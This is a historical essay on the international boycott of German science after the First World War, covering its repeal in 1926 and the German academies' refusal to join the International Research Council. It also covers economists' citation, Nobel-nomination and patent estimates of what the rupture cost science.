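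Their subject was young, with no prewar association to fight over and no national committees to consult, so two organisers from opposite sides of the war could write directly to the people they wanted. Engineers in several countries were also working on the same aviation problems and needed each other's results. Ernst Cohen, a chemist in Utrecht, held two similar informal meetings for chemists from both sides in 1921 and 1922. But chemistry already had an official union under French leadership, and Cohen's meetings remained an experiment alongside it.

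Mittag-Leffler's approach required no travel. He asked leading mathematicians in France, Germany and elsewhere to write for his journal, *Acta Mathematica*, so that former enemies would at least appear together in print. He had some success, and his 1921 volume in memory of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré included essays by Max Planck and Wilhelm Wien, both signatories of the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. This was a considerable gesture from Wien, who in 1914 had wanted German physicists to cite less English work. But Mittag-Leffler depended on authors agreeing to write, and Landau's refusal the next year shows how easily one offended author could defeat the plan. The plan also did nothing for younger mathematicians not yet famous enough to be asked.

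### Russia, Copenhagen and Rockefeller money

German scientists also sought ties with Soviet Russia, which was outside the IRC too. The two governments restored diplomatic relations by the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922. Scientific visits increased, and from 1925 German and Soviet doctors published a joint medical journal. Planck was among the German guests in Leningrad and Moscow when the Russian Academy of Sciences celebrated its 200th anniversary in September 1925.

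These ties gave German scientists an audience and eased the isolation of Soviet scientists, who were in some ways more cut off than the Germans. The ties also suited both governments, which had few other friends, and their backing made visits and joint projects easier to arrange. But the ties could not replace contact with Britain, France and the United States, where much of the best research was being done. The anniversary was a partial exception, because the British geneticist William Bateson also attended.

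For physicists, Copenhagen was more important. Denmark had been neutral, and Bohr had opened his institute for theoretical physics there in 1921 with help from the Carlsberg Foundation. Navarro considers the institute a central meeting place for quantum physicists in the 1920s, and thinks it prepared the ground for the Solvay conference of 1927, to which the Germans returned. Bohr could invite whom he liked. Visitors usually stayed for months, so they could work through a half-finished theory together, which a week's congress did not allow.

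From 1923 American money made such stays much easier. The International Education Board, one of the Rockefeller family's charities, helped to pay for an extension to Bohr's institute and gave young scientists fellowships to work abroad. It chose fellows individually on the advice of senior scientists, without needing approval from any national academy, and Germans were eligible. This came close to Wilson's recommendation to Picard that people travel as scientists rather than as representatives of their countries. But the scheme was small and did little for established professors, whom the boycott had offended most.

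Werner Heisenberg, a 22-year-old from Göttingen, was one of the early fellows. He went to Copenhagen in September 1924, a month after the mathematicians had met in Toronto without any Germans, and worked with Bohr and Bohr's Dutch assistant Hendrik Kramers on how atoms scatter light. He returned to Göttingen the following spring, and in July 1925 he finished a paper that grew directly out of this work and founded quantum mechanics.

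## How the exclusion was lifted and why Germany stayed out, 1925 to 1931

The members of the International Research Council (IRC) first fought over the exclusion clause at their general assembly in July 1922. Sweden's delegates proposed a more lenient attitude towards the Germans, and the French and Belgians refused. Even a weaker version of the proposal drew shouts of "Never!", according to *Hendrik Lorentz, Robert Millikan, and interwar reconciliation* (van Delft, 2022), which is based on the two physicists' papers. The same assembly decided to invite Egypt, Peru and Morocco, according to notes to the IRC's printed statutes.

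Opinion had shifted by July 1925, when the Dutch and Danish delegates jointly proposed lifting the ban. Lorentz argued hard for it, and most of those present voted in favour. The motion failed because an amendment needed two-thirds of the whole membership and many members had not come to Brussels. Siegmund-Schultze calls the margin narrow, but van Delft points out that the motion would have failed even if every delegation present had supported it.

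Eleven months later, on 29 June 1926, an extraordinary assembly struck out the clause. According to the historian Conrad Grau's *Die Preußische Akademie und die Wiederanknüpfung internationaler Wissenschaftskontakte nach 1918*, a study of the Prussian Academy's files, Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands proposed the repeal. None of these historians gives a tally for any of the three votes, so one can only infer who changed sides. The British, Americans and Italians had probably done so by 1924, when their mathematicians at Toronto backed the motion to end the ban. The French and Belgians held out longer. They needed few allies to block a change, so at least one of them probably gave way in 1926 or stopped looking for support.

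In a letter of 15 April, *To Hendrik A. Lorentz*, Einstein (1926) wrote that Max Planck and Fritz Haber had told him preparatory talks with the Germans would have a better chance in Paris, where Émile Picard, the IRC's president, could attend. Planck and Haber presumably did not expect Picard to refuse all discussion, which hints that the French side was open to talks.

### What changed between the two votes

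American scientists were pressing for repeal well before 1925. By May 1924 George Ellery Hale thought the delay he had wanted in 1917 had lasted long enough, and wrote to Arthur Schuster that the IRC could not "afford" to let the "iron hand" of the French wreck it. Robert Millikan, who stood in for Hale on the executive committee, felt even more strongly. After a meeting that year he had "not the slightest doubt" that Germany would be invited the following July. He also warned Lorentz that the IRC would "go to pieces" if the 1925 assembly did nothing. Lorentz asked him only for "benevolent neutrality", perhaps because he feared that open American pressure would harden French opposition.

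After the defeat some of the neutrals talked of leaving. In September 1925 Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, told Augustus Trowbridge of the Rockefeller Foundation that the Scandinavian countries would most likely withdraw from the IRC if the boycott continued. "Scientifically, the Germans are as important to us as any nation", they said, and their anger surprised Trowbridge. A warning from two professors carried less weight than formal notice from an academy, but it matched what Hale and Millikan already feared. The IRC could not easily have called itself international without the Scandinavians.

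In October 1925 the governments of Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy agreed the Locarno treaties, in which Germany accepted its post-war borders with France and Belgium. French and Belgian delegates had held out in the IRC against lifting the exclusion, so scientists from those two countries were now taking a harder line towards Germany than their governments were.

The Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 15* recounts that Einstein thought Locarno was the best thing that had happened that year, and concluded that politicians were "more sensible" than scholars. He had recent evidence for this. In the autumn he had drafted the Prussian Academy's tribute to Lorentz on the fiftieth anniversary of Lorentz's doctorate, including a paragraph on his work to reconcile European scientists. The presiding secretary, Gustav Roethe, disliked the paragraph, and Planck had to tell Einstein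 that it must be removed. In January 1926 Einstein discussed the boycott in Paris with Paul Painlevé, who had attended the IRC's founding conference there in 1918. After returning to Berlin, he told Painlevé that the German government favoured renewed ties but had to avoid alarming conservative scholars, according to the Einstein Papers.

In January 1926 Lorentz gained a new position from which to mediate when he succeeded Henri Bergson as chairman of the League of Nations' International Committee on Intellectual Co-operation. The committee was a group of well-known scholars who advised the League on academic exchange. Dutch representatives held talks in Berlin in March and came away hopeful, but on 14 June the Dutch academy told the Prussian academy that it was somewhat disappointed by the Germans' latest resolutions. It promised to do everything it could in Brussels to open the IRC anyway.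 Germany and Austria could then decide whether to join or stay out.

Historians weigh these causes differently. Schroeder-Gudehus, in *Vorausgeschickt*, gives much of the credit to the neutral academies and then to the pressure that followed Locarno. Fox puts more weight on the Locarno treaties, after which he thinks the IRC "had no choice but to review its statutes". The order of events suggests that both mattered. The neutrals and Americans already had a majority in July 1925, so Locarno did not create the demand for repeal. But that majority was too small for repeal, and Locarno was the biggest change before the next vote.

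The motion could also have passed without much change in French or Belgian views if members who had missed the 1925 assembly came to the special one. Neither van Delft nor Grau says who attended.

### A direct invitation, or eligibility through the League?

Germany joined the League of Nations too late for its membership to explain the repeal in June 1926. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *March 1926* records that negotiations on admitting Germany failed on 17 March in a dispute over seats on the League's council. Germany did not join until September. This casts doubt on Fox's account, in which the 1926 assembly made any League member eligible for the IRC. Under that rule alone, Germany would still have been ineligible in June.

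A note to the statutes printed in 1928 records that on 29 June the assembly decided to invite Austria, Bulgaria, Germany and Hungary by name. (It does not mention Turkey, the successor to the Ottoman Empire.) Grau and Schroeder-Gudehus also describe a direct invitation. League membership may have become another route for countries without an invitation, but it cannot have been a general requirement, because the United States had helped to found the IRC and never joined the League, and Morocco, invited in 1922, was a French protectorate.

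In the summer of 1926 there was an attempt to arrange a meeting that might persuade the Germans to accept, but van Delft reports that it failed because Germany was not yet a member of the League of Nations.

### Seven years of counter-boycott

The German academies had decided to keep away long before the invitation came. In October 1919, three months after the Allies approved the exclusion clause, the academies of Berlin, Göttingen, Heidelberg, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna met in Berlin. They advised German scholars, universities and libraries to show the greatest reserve towards former enemy countries. If a foreign institution asked for information, publications or material, they were not to comply until it had proved it would deal with Germans on fully equal terms. Grau calls this a kind of counter-boycott.

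The academies also hoped to revive the International Association of Academies (IAA), in which several of them had held seats. In 1921 they declared that it still existed. The Swedish and Finnish academies agreed, while Amsterdam and Copenhagen regarded it as defunct. At the end of 1925 Vladimir Steklov, vice-president of the Russian academy, took up the idea on a visit to Berlin. His colleagues supported it in principle but worried that a joint appeal by Russia and the Central Powers would look political. The theologian Adolf von Harnack, one of the 93 signatories, did not expect it to work and preferred to replace both the old association and the new bodies. Steklov died in May 1926, a month before the IRC's vote, and the plan went no further.

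Einstein had already warned Lorentz on 12 April that Planck had met unexpectedly strong resistance among German academicians. Einstein wrote that Haber was not wanted at the consultations because he "isn't enough of a full-blooded German for those people". Haber came from a Jewish family. In a letter to Paul Ehrenfest that month, Einstein complained that the Germans were talking "in a beastly way" about the IRC.

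### The government says yes, the academies say no

The British government sent the formal invitation to the German government because Germany had five academies of equal rank, none of which could speak for the others. Wilhelm Külz, the interior minister, wrote on 15 November 1926 that he did not think Germany could refuse, given its foreign policy. His letter did not reach the Prussian Academy until January.

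Meanwhile the academies had met in Munich and found no reason to change course. They objected that the IRC was a political body and that it separated the natural sciences from the humanities, whereas each German academy covered both and could not join in part. The Vienna academy added, in a draft reply, that votes in the IRC depended on the population of states, which seemed to endanger purely scientific work. In January 1927 the Berlin members no longer insisted that the IRC expressly retract its earlier decisions, but as a further condition they wanted a positive declaration restoring Germany's honour before any talks began. The Dutch academy had already warned them that it considered demands for retractions impossible, whichever side made them.

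Some of this was reasonable, and Edwin Bidwell Wilson had made a similar complaint to Picard about national representation. But Wilson wanted scientists to come as individuals, while the academies wanted an organisation of academies like the old one. They also insisted that German-speaking academies act as a bloc. In April 1927 the Viennese argued strongly for joining, but they would not join alone, so the bloc policy kept them out too.

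On 20 April 1927 officials and representatives of the academies met at the Foreign Office in Berlin. The officials complained that people abroad could not understand why the Germans would not climb out of the trenches now that the shooting had stopped. If the academies refused to join the IRC, the government might have to form a separate research council and join through that. The academies' representatives replied that hardly anyone would agree to sit on it. In a memorandum approved the next month, they called the IRC superfluous and said it would be best if it soon disappeared.

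Their best argument was that they had little to lose by waiting. The memorandum gave figures for international congresses:

| Years | Congresses | Closed to Germans | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–1924 | 135 | 86 | 64% |
| 1925 | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| 1926 | 86 | 13 | 15% |

These totals are rough, and Karl Kerkhof's later count for 1926 is higher. Grau advises readers to look at the trend. The academies concluded that the boycott had collapsed too completely for anyone to restore it to punish them for declining. They were probably right. The IRC was in a weak position because it was offering to end an exclusion that most congress organisers had already dropped.

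The Foreign Office kept the memorandum to itself, because it thought that passing it on would end the negotiations. In December it asked whether the academies would tolerate delegates chosen by the government. The Prussian Academy answered that it would never recognise them as representatives of science. Such an arrangement might suit Morocco or Tunis, it said, but Germany had learned bodies of its own. (The IRC had invited Tunis in 1925, at the assembly that turned down Germany.)

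Under government pressure, the German academies finally agreed on 22 December 1927 to talks in a neutral country, to begin no earlier than March. Lorentz was already trying to arrange a small meeting of Einstein, several of their presidents and members of the IRC's executive committee. He was willing to discuss changing the IRC if that would bring the Germans in. The Germans refused to travel to Geneva, so the planners considered Haarlem, where Lorentz lived. Then Albert Dufour-Féronce, the senior German official at the League, withdrew, and Lorentz feared that little would come of a meeting without official standing. On 20 January 1928 he began a letter to Millikan about the plan, but he fell ill before finishing it and died on 4 February. That month the Prussian education ministry told the academy that the mediator had died and that the Foreign Office considered the matter dormant.

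Grau mostly blames the academies for Germany's absence, though he adds that the government never gave them a convincing plan. *Whose World?* (von Oertzen, 2016) describes a different choice by Germany's national association of university women, which joined its international federation in 1926 and immediately asked for German to be used there. The academies could also have tried joining first and negotiating as members.

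The academies' dealings with the Union Académique Internationale, the humanities federation, suggest that their demands were not just a pretext for staying away. They objected to its permanent seat in Brussels and its use of French, but they negotiated in a friendlier tone and joined in 1935, after it had changed its statutes to meet their conditions. By then, however, the Nazis were in power, and Heinrich Lüders, a secretary of the Prussian Academy, gave another reason for accepting. He wrote that Germany had too few friends abroad to reject friendly offers.

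### Back at the congresses

Individual scientists began restoring ties before the academies did. In April 1926, more than two months before the IRC's vote, Einstein accepted a place on the Solvay committee because Lorentz had told him that it would invite Germans again. Germans returned to the Solvay conference in 1927. The French also attended the 1926 physiologists' congress in Stockholm in large numbers. The German academies claimed that the French came because they feared isolating themselves.

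The mathematicians met at Bologna in September 1928. Salvatore Pincherle, president of the International Mathematical Union, had made a special effort to open the congress to every country. David Hilbert, who had refused to sign the manifesto in 1914, led the German delegation, and the audience gave the Germans a standing ovation. Ludwig Bieberbach and Erhard Schmidt of Berlin stayed away. They objected, among other things, to an excursion to Riva del Garda, which Italy had taken from Austria after the war. Siegmund-Schultze notes the paradox that two opponents of the boycott were now boycotting an open congress, and says that such resistance was common in the late 1920s. Germany did not join the mathematical union until after the Second World War.

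The chemists went further. In September 1930 the general assembly of their union met at Liège, in Belgium, the country where Haber had directed the first chlorine attack. The assembly gave a large German delegation another ovation and elected Haber vice-president for four years, although Germany was still outside the IRC and so could not formally belong to the union. Members expected him to become president eventually, but he died in 1934.

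Honours between the academies were slower to return. Grau finds that the Académie des Sciences in Paris elected only one German between the wars. It elected Einstein in June 1933, three months after he resigned from the Prussian Academy.

By 1930 the IRC no longer controlled who attended congresses, or even who held office in its unions. That July its members began the procedure for replacing it, and the International Council of Scientific Unions took over in 1931. The new council was a federation that let each union run its own affairs, without the central control that the IRC's founders had wanted in 1919. The German academies had decided in 1929 to wait quietly for this reform. In 1932 they recorded that the question of joining was not at all pressing. A year later Lüders was still telling foreign colleagues that the international bodies had to satisfy the academies' wishes first. The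 West German academies joined the council in 1952 and the East Germans in 1961.

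## What the rupture cost science: the measurements

The German academies argued in 1927 that they had little to lose by staying out of the International Research Council. It is harder to judge whether science as a whole had lost much since 1914, because nobody can see the papers that scientists would have written if they had not been divided. Iaria and fellow economists made the most thorough attempt to estimate the loss, using citations, publications, Nobel Prize nominations and patents.

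*Frontier Knowledge and the Creation of Ideas* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2016), an early version of the study, found that papers citing the top 1% of research had a 2.1% chance of becoming highly cited themselves, against 0.5% for papers that cited no leading work. This may be because reading the best research helps people do good work, or because the best scientists mostly cite one another. The war cut some scientists off from the leading work in their field much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their talent, so comparing the two groups gives a better idea of how much access mattered.

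### The data

Iaria and colleagues used a commercial citation database to collect the papers, with their references, that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930. They needed to know which country each author worked in, but most journals of the time did not print this. Max Planck's 1901 paper on radiation, for example, lists no university. The researchers looked authors up in the world directories of professors for 1900 and 1914. If that failed, they searched the same journal for another paper under the same name that did give an address. The American physicist Arthur Compton gave no address in a 1920 paper but gave one in 1923, so they counted both papers as American.

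The citation results rest on about three references per paper, across 35,126 papers. The average paper in the sample has 17.6 references, of which 7.4 are to work from the preceding five years. Of those 7.4, 4.6 are to papers in the 160 journals, and the country is known for only 3.0 of these. The database also covers English-language and German journals better than French ones.

The researchers measured breakthroughs using the 993 people nominated for a science Nobel Prize between 1905 and 1945. To measure technology, they searched the full text of more than 2.5 million American patents from 1920 to 1979.

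### Late journals

Librarians at Harvard stamped each journal issue when it arrived, so the stamps show how long delivery took. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. The delay was still close to 150 days in 1919 and close to 100 between 1921 and 1923, and it was almost back to normal by 1927. Delays for the *Annalen der Physik*, which had published Einstein's 1905 papers, followed a similar course.

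Allied journals also arrived late, but not nearly as late. The delay for the *Comptes Rendus* of the Paris academy rose from 21 days to 45 in 1917 and 57 in 1919, then recovered after 1921. The delay for *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27 during the war and was down to 19 by 1921. The *Annalen* was delayed much less in reaching Heidelberg than in reaching Harvard, so slow German printers were not the main problem.

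The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. Iaria and Waldinger gave averages of more than 600 days for German journals during the war and about 68 days in 1921 and 1923.

### The citation regression

To measure how far scientists stopped using each other's work, Iaria and colleagues sorted each paper's recent references into three groups: research from home, from foreign countries inside the same camp, and from outside the camp. In their example, an American paper's recent references are to two American papers, one British paper and one German paper, so its home share is 0.5 and its inside and outside shares are 0.25 each.

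Every paper contributes these three shares to the following equation:

share = ω₁·Out + ω₂·(Out × Post) + ι₁·In + ι₂·(In × Post) + paper effect + error

"Out" is 1 for a paper's outside share and 0 for its other two shares, and "In" is 1 for the inside share and 0 for the other two. "Post" is 1 if the paper appeared after 1914. The home share has no term because it is the baseline. So ω₁ is the outside share minus the home share before the war, and ι₁ is the inside share minus the home share before the war. In the four-reference example, both differences would be 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The important terms are ω₂ and ι₂, the changes in those differences after 1914. The paper effect adds the same amount to all three of a paper's shares, and the error is whatever is left.

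They estimated ω₂ at −0.22 and ι₂ at −0.07 for the whole period after 1914. The table gives their estimates for each part of that period, along with a measure based on paper titles.

| Change from before the war, relative to home | War | Boycott | After the boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to research outside the camp | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Share of citations to foreign research inside the camp | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
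| Similarity to titles from outside the camp, in standard deviations | −0.46 | −0.53 | −0.43 |

The last figure for research inside the camp, −0.05, is too small to distinguish from zero.

Titles are a useful check because they do not depend on whom a scientist chose to credit. The researchers compared them with latent semantic analysis, which treats words such as "manifold" and "topology" as related if they turn up in similar contexts. For each paper they found the most similar recent title from home, from inside the camp and from outside it. After 1914 the closest titles from the enemy camp became less similar by about half a standard deviation, relative to the closest titles from home. The two camps were drifting towards different subjects. Leaving out chemistry, where weapons research might explain such a drift, hardly changed the result. Papers from neutral countries showed no comparable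 change in their titles or citations.

### What the 85% decline means

Iaria and colleagues describe the overall fall of 0.22 as a decline of about 85%. Scientists did not drop 85% of their citations to the other side, though the figure is easily read that way.

The 85% figure is the coefficient divided by the prewar outside share, which works out at about 0.26. But the coefficient is the change in the outside share minus the change in the home share, so it also becomes more negative when scientists cite more work from home. Suppose the outside share fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and the home share rose by the same 0.11. The coefficient would be −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.22, and 0.22 is 85% of 0.26. The outside share itself would have fallen by only 0.11, or 42%.

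The three shares of a paper add up to one, so the published coefficients allow a closer estimate. Given the values of ω₂ and ι₂, the home share must have risen by about 0.10 and the outside share must have fallen by about 0.12, a drop of nearly half, averaged over all the years from the outbreak of war to 1930.

The drop in citations to the other camp was much larger in the worst years than on average. In the yearly estimates, the outside share was 0.35 below the home share before the war and 0.71 below it around the end of the war and the start of the boycott. By the same arithmetic, the other camp's share of recent citations fell from about 26% before the war to about 7% at the low point. The home share rose from about 61% to 78%, while the share for foreign countries in the same camp stayed at about 14%. So scientists made up the difference by citing more work from their own country, not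 from their allies.

Using this calculation, Iaria and colleagues report that citations to top 1% papers from outside the camp fell by 131%, against 95% for the top 3% and the top 5%. They define the top 1% as the papers with the most citations in their field up to the present day. The coefficient for the top 1% is −0.021, and the prewar outside share was about 0.016. The outside share cannot have fallen by more than the full 0.016, so at least 0.005 of the coefficient must come from extra citations to top research at home.

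### Ignorance or refusal

Scientists may have stopped citing enemy research because they did not know about it or because they refused to credit it. Wien's 1914 appeal to cite English work less shows that some physicists favoured withholding credit.

To test whether citations to enemy work had fallen because of hostility or because scientists did not know about new work, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to prewar research, which both sides had been able to read when it came out. If hostility had been the main cause, citations to older enemy work should have fallen too. They did not fall after 1914 for work from any prewar year in the study. Leaving out chemists, who had the most reason to resent each other because of poison gas, also made little difference. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists did not know what the other side had recently published.

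This is good evidence against a widespread refusal to cite, but not against a refusal to read. A German physicist who had built his work on a British paper of 1912 could hardly avoid citing it, but he could easily ignore the latest British journals. The citation data do not show whether someone refused to read a journal or could not get it.

The Harvard stamps suggest that late delivery explains only part of the drop in citations. In 1917 the extra wait for the German chemistry journal was about 475 days, roughly a quarter of the five years that count as recent. By 1921 to 1923 it had fallen to about 75 days, or 4% of the five years, yet citations to the other camp were still far below their prewar level. Harvard had one of the best-funded university libraries in the world, and others probably waited longer. Even so, much of the gap in the early 1920s must have had other causes, such as the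 loss of correspondence, visits and congresses, or a lack of interest in the other side's work.

A missing citation can also have an ordinary explanation, as in an exchange printed by Carlson and De Angelis. In 1911 the Italian physicist Domenico Pacini lowered an instrument into the sea and found that part of the penetrating radiation in the air did not come from the ground. In March 1920 he complained to Victor Hess, the Austrian balloonist, that a published lecture by Hess left out the Italian measurements. Pacini had not known of the lecture before, and during the war he had read some of Hess's work only in summaries. Hess replied that he was glad to restore links the war had severed, and that he knew Pacini's measurements well but had never meant the lecture to be complete.

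### Nobel nominations

Hostility is easier to see in nominations for the Nobel Prize. *Internationalism in Science as a Casualty of the First World War* (Crawford 1988) uses them to study relations between German and Allied scientists. The prizes suit this purpose because Swedish scientists chose the winners but invited nominations from former laureates and from professors at a changing list of foreign universities. Crawford, John Heilbron and Rebecca Ullrich had earlier compiled a census of the nominators and candidates.

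Physics Today's *The international aspirations of the Nobel Prize* (2017) summarises Crawford's findings for physics. For the first fifteen years, nominators largely lived up to the prize's international aims. In 1915 and 1916, every German nomination went to a German, compared with 54% over the period from 1901 to 1965.

From 1916 to 1920, scientists from Allied countries nominated a physicist from the Central Powers for the Nobel Prize only twice. The French physicist Pierre Weiss nominated Einstein in 1917. George Ellery Hale had nominated Johannes Stark in 1916, when the United States was still neutral. Stark was an odd choice because he had removed Curie's and Rutherford's names from the title page of his yearbook.

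Planck received 20 nominations in those years, 18 of them from Germany, and the Swedish academy still gave him the prize for 1918. The British and French physicists who passed him over must have known of him, because he had done his most famous work long before the war and had sat with several of them at the first Solvay Conference. Nominations were confidential, so fear of public anger is not a good explanation either. The pattern continued after the war, when Einstein was the only German physicist whom French, British and American nominators seemed to tolerate. The exclusion clause did not apply to the Nobel Prize, so these scientists were avoiding Germans without being required to.

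Citations and nominations may show different patterns because scientists can be willing to acknowledge a useful result long before they are willing to ask others to honour the person who produced it. There were also few nominators. Even in the 1920s, the physics prize drew only about 35 nominations a year worldwide.

### Fewer papers

A scientist who cites less foreign work does not necessarily do worse research, so Iaria and colleagues counted the papers published each year from 1905 to 1930 by 8,734 scientists who held a university post by 1914. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with those in fields that had relied on leading research from home.

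Their main example compares American biochemists with American biologists. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before the war 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%, because much of the best biology was American or British. The break with Germany should have hurt the biochemists more.

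The equation follows the same logic as the one for citations:

publications = β₁·(outside reliance × Post) + β₂·(inside reliance × Post) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

Reliance is the share of prewar references, in a given field and country, that cited leading research from outside the country's camp or from other countries within it. The scientist effect accounts for lasting differences between individuals, and the year effect removes anything that affected everyone equally in a given year. The controls cover reliance on ordinary research and the normal rise and fall of output over a career.

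When "leading" means the top 1%, β₁ is −1.73 standard deviations. This would be the loss for a field that took all its references from top papers in the enemy camp, which no field did. For American biochemists compared with biologists, it implies a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.15 papers a year, about 30% of their output. Physicists in Italy were among the most dependent on the other camp, and their estimated loss is 55% compared with a field that relied only on leading research from home.

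The losses for scientists who had relied on their own allies were about half as large and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two groups is uncertain, because a gap this large would turn up about 14% of the time even if it made no difference whether scientists had relied on enemies or allies. The evidence that losing the other side's research hurt scientists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt them more than losing touch with their allies did.

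### The top 1%

The estimate shrinks from −1.73 to −0.78 when "leading" means the top 3%, and to −0.38 when it means the top 5%. Iaria and colleagues conclude that losing access to the very best research did at least twice as much harm, and that the frontier of knowledge is narrow.

The coefficients are hard to compare directly, because they measure the loss per unit of reliance and there are far fewer references to the top 1% than to the top 3%. Multiplying each coefficient by the average share of references that went to such papers outside the camp gives a loss of about 0.022 standard deviations for the top 1% and 0.023 for the top 3%. The top 3% includes the top 1%, so the papers ranked just below the top 1% seem to have added almost nothing to the loss. This supports the paper's conclusion only loosely, because the margin of error on the coefficient for the top 1% is about 1.25 either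 way.

The paper also reports that, in absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half, but the less productive half lost more relative to its prewar output.

### Breakthroughs and patents

Iaria and colleagues counted as a breakthrough each Nobel nominee's most cited paper from before his last nomination. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign research had about a one in a thousand chance of publishing such a paper in any given year. The estimated fall in that chance for American biochemists, relative to biologists, was also about one in a thousand, so their chance effectively disappeared.

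This result is striking, but the sample included only 234 nominees. The measure also depends on nominations, which Crawford showed were far from impartial during these years. A scientist whose likely supporters were in enemy countries could have missed a nomination without doing worse work, and such scientists were probably more common in fields that relied on enemy research. Many nominations came much later, up to 1945, which should weaken this bias but may not remove it.

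Iaria and colleagues measured new ideas by counting the words that a scientist was the first to use in the title of a paper, such as "magnetron" in 1923. They then searched for those words in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Neither count depends on anyone's opinion of the author. "Magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens, appeared more than 9,500 times. "Electroencephalogram" appeared seven times, though recording brain waves became an important medical tool, so the patent count is a crude guide to usefulness. American biochemists fell behind biologists by 0.07 standard deviations in new words and by 0.05 in words that inventors later used. These effects are modest, but they suggest that the damage reached technology decades later.

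### What the design rules out

Iaria and colleagues tested whether other wartime disruption, rather than the loss of foreign journals, could explain their main result, and the result held each time. They controlled for fighting on a country's territory and for its military and civilian deaths. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. They also left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and they counted only papers in journals from the author's own camp, in case enemy editors were rejecting their papers.

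The finding also held in a stricter comparison within the same camp, field and year, such as between British and American chemists in 1919. A shock that hit all Allied chemists equally cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Among American scientists alone, who were far from any battlefield, fields that had relied on the enemy camp also fell behind after 1914. With only 11 fields to compare, that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

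Before the war, the fields that relied on the other camp had been improving faster than the rest. The authors take this to mean they have, if anything, underestimated the damage. One could argue instead that these fields were catching up and would have slowed anyway, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to do so just as war broke out.

This method cannot measure the total loss to science, because the year effect removes any loss that all scientists shared equally. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap between the two groups, in the same way as the 85% figure. Journals have limited space, so if British chemists submitted fewer papers, editors may have printed more American ones. The same pages would then be counted twice, once as a British loss and again as an American gain. The war also brought some gains. Iaria and colleagues cite work by Petra Moser and Alessandra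 Voena, who found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s because the United States had licensed confiscated German patents to American firms.

*A Century of Science* (Dong and Shen, 2017) offers some evidence of the general loss from a larger dataset of 89 million papers. It found that scientific output doubled about every 12 years between 1900 and 2015, and that growth faltered only twice, around 1915 and around 1940. The paper did not study the boycott, and its figures for the early years are hard to reconcile with those of Iaria and colleagues. Only about 10% of citations in its data crossed a border between 1900 and 1924, whereas about 40% of citations to recent work did so before the war in the 160 journals that Iaria and colleagues studied. One reason may be that Dong and Shen located papers by their authors' institutions, which journals then seldom printed. Leading journals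 were probably also more international than the rest. If so, the break affected leading scientists most, and many ordinary scientists had less foreign contact to lose.

### War or boycott?

Whether the war or the boycott did more damage matters because the Allied academies could have voted to end the boycott, while scientists could not have stopped the war. The main productivity estimates combine everything after 1914 into one period. The citation estimates separate the war from the boycott, but the falls of 0.22 in the war and 0.25 in the boycott are too close, given their margins of error, to say which was larger. The data for the two periods also overlap, because a paper published in 1919 counts as citing recent work if it cites anything from 1915 onwards. A low figure for the early boycott therefore partly reflects wartime isolation.

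The timing suggests that the war caused most of the decline in citations. Citations reached their low point around the end of the fighting and began to recover after 1919, when nearly all international congresses were still closed to Germans. If the boycott had been the main cause, citations would probably have stayed low until the congresses reopened.

The boycott may still have slowed the recovery. By 1923 wartime research no longer counted as recent, so the war could reduce citations after that only through its after-effects, such as broken friendships or the inflation that left many German libraries unable to afford foreign journals. The boycott also tended to reduce citations, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

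Citations to the other camp were still low after the boycott, with a coefficient of −0.19. This suggests that repeal made little difference, but part of the gap may come from the growth of American science. Scientists in large countries cite more work from home, so a rising number of American papers would raise the average home share even if nobody changed their habits. Iaria and colleagues write that the paper effect controls for such differences between countries. It cannot do so fully, because it shifts all three of a paper's citation shares by the same amount, while countries differ in how their papers divide citations among the three. This problem is less worrying because they got similar results using only authors who already had a post by 1914. The growth of American science was too gradual to have produced the sudden drop during the war, but it could explain some of the incomplete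 recovery.

Physiologists readmitted Germans to their congress in 1923, but mathematicians did not until 1928. Comparing the two fields would give a sharper test of whether exclusion from congresses did much harm in itself. If it did, physiologists should have gone back to citing the other camp several years before mathematicians did.

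## What scientific bodies changed afterwards, and how they treated Russia from 2022

The council that replaced the International Research Council (IRC) in 1931 let the unions run their own affairs. In resolutions in 1934 and 1937, the Dutch academy asked the council to take a stand against nationalism. According to Somsen, the chemist Hugo Kruyt and the physicist Jan Burgers wrote them. Both were socialists, and unlike Eijkman they thought national military pride was the opposite of science. Older Dutch colleagues complained that they were mixing science with politics.

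German scientists returned faster after the Second World War than after the First. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, admitted West Germany in 1951, six years after the surrender, and the West German academies joined the council a year later. After 1918, the German academies were not invited for almost eight years, and they turned the invitation down. Politics probably mattered more than better rules. Elzinga points out in *UNESCO and the Politics of International Cooperation in the Realm of Science* that Italy, Japan and West Germany strengthened the Western side of an organisation that the Soviet Union did not join until 1954.

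### The rule against discrimination

In 1958 the council's general assembly affirmed in writing that scientists of every country could take part in international science regardless of race, religion or political philosophy. The council's successor since 2018, the International Science Council, opposes discrimination on a longer list of grounds, including citizenship and political opinion.

*Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a collection of statements mostly by physicists and peace researchers, includes one by Michel Spiro and Jens Vigen, the president and secretary-general of the physics union, IUPAP. They write that nobody should keep a scientist out of a conference "on the basis of their nationality or their affiliation". They cite Article 3 of the union's articles, last revised in October 2021, which commits it to "supporting the free circulation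 of scientists". According to them, the union has defended this position since its foundation a hundred years ago. That overstates its record, because the union began under IRC rules that barred Germany, and its early leaders resisted those rules mainly by leaving the union dormant.

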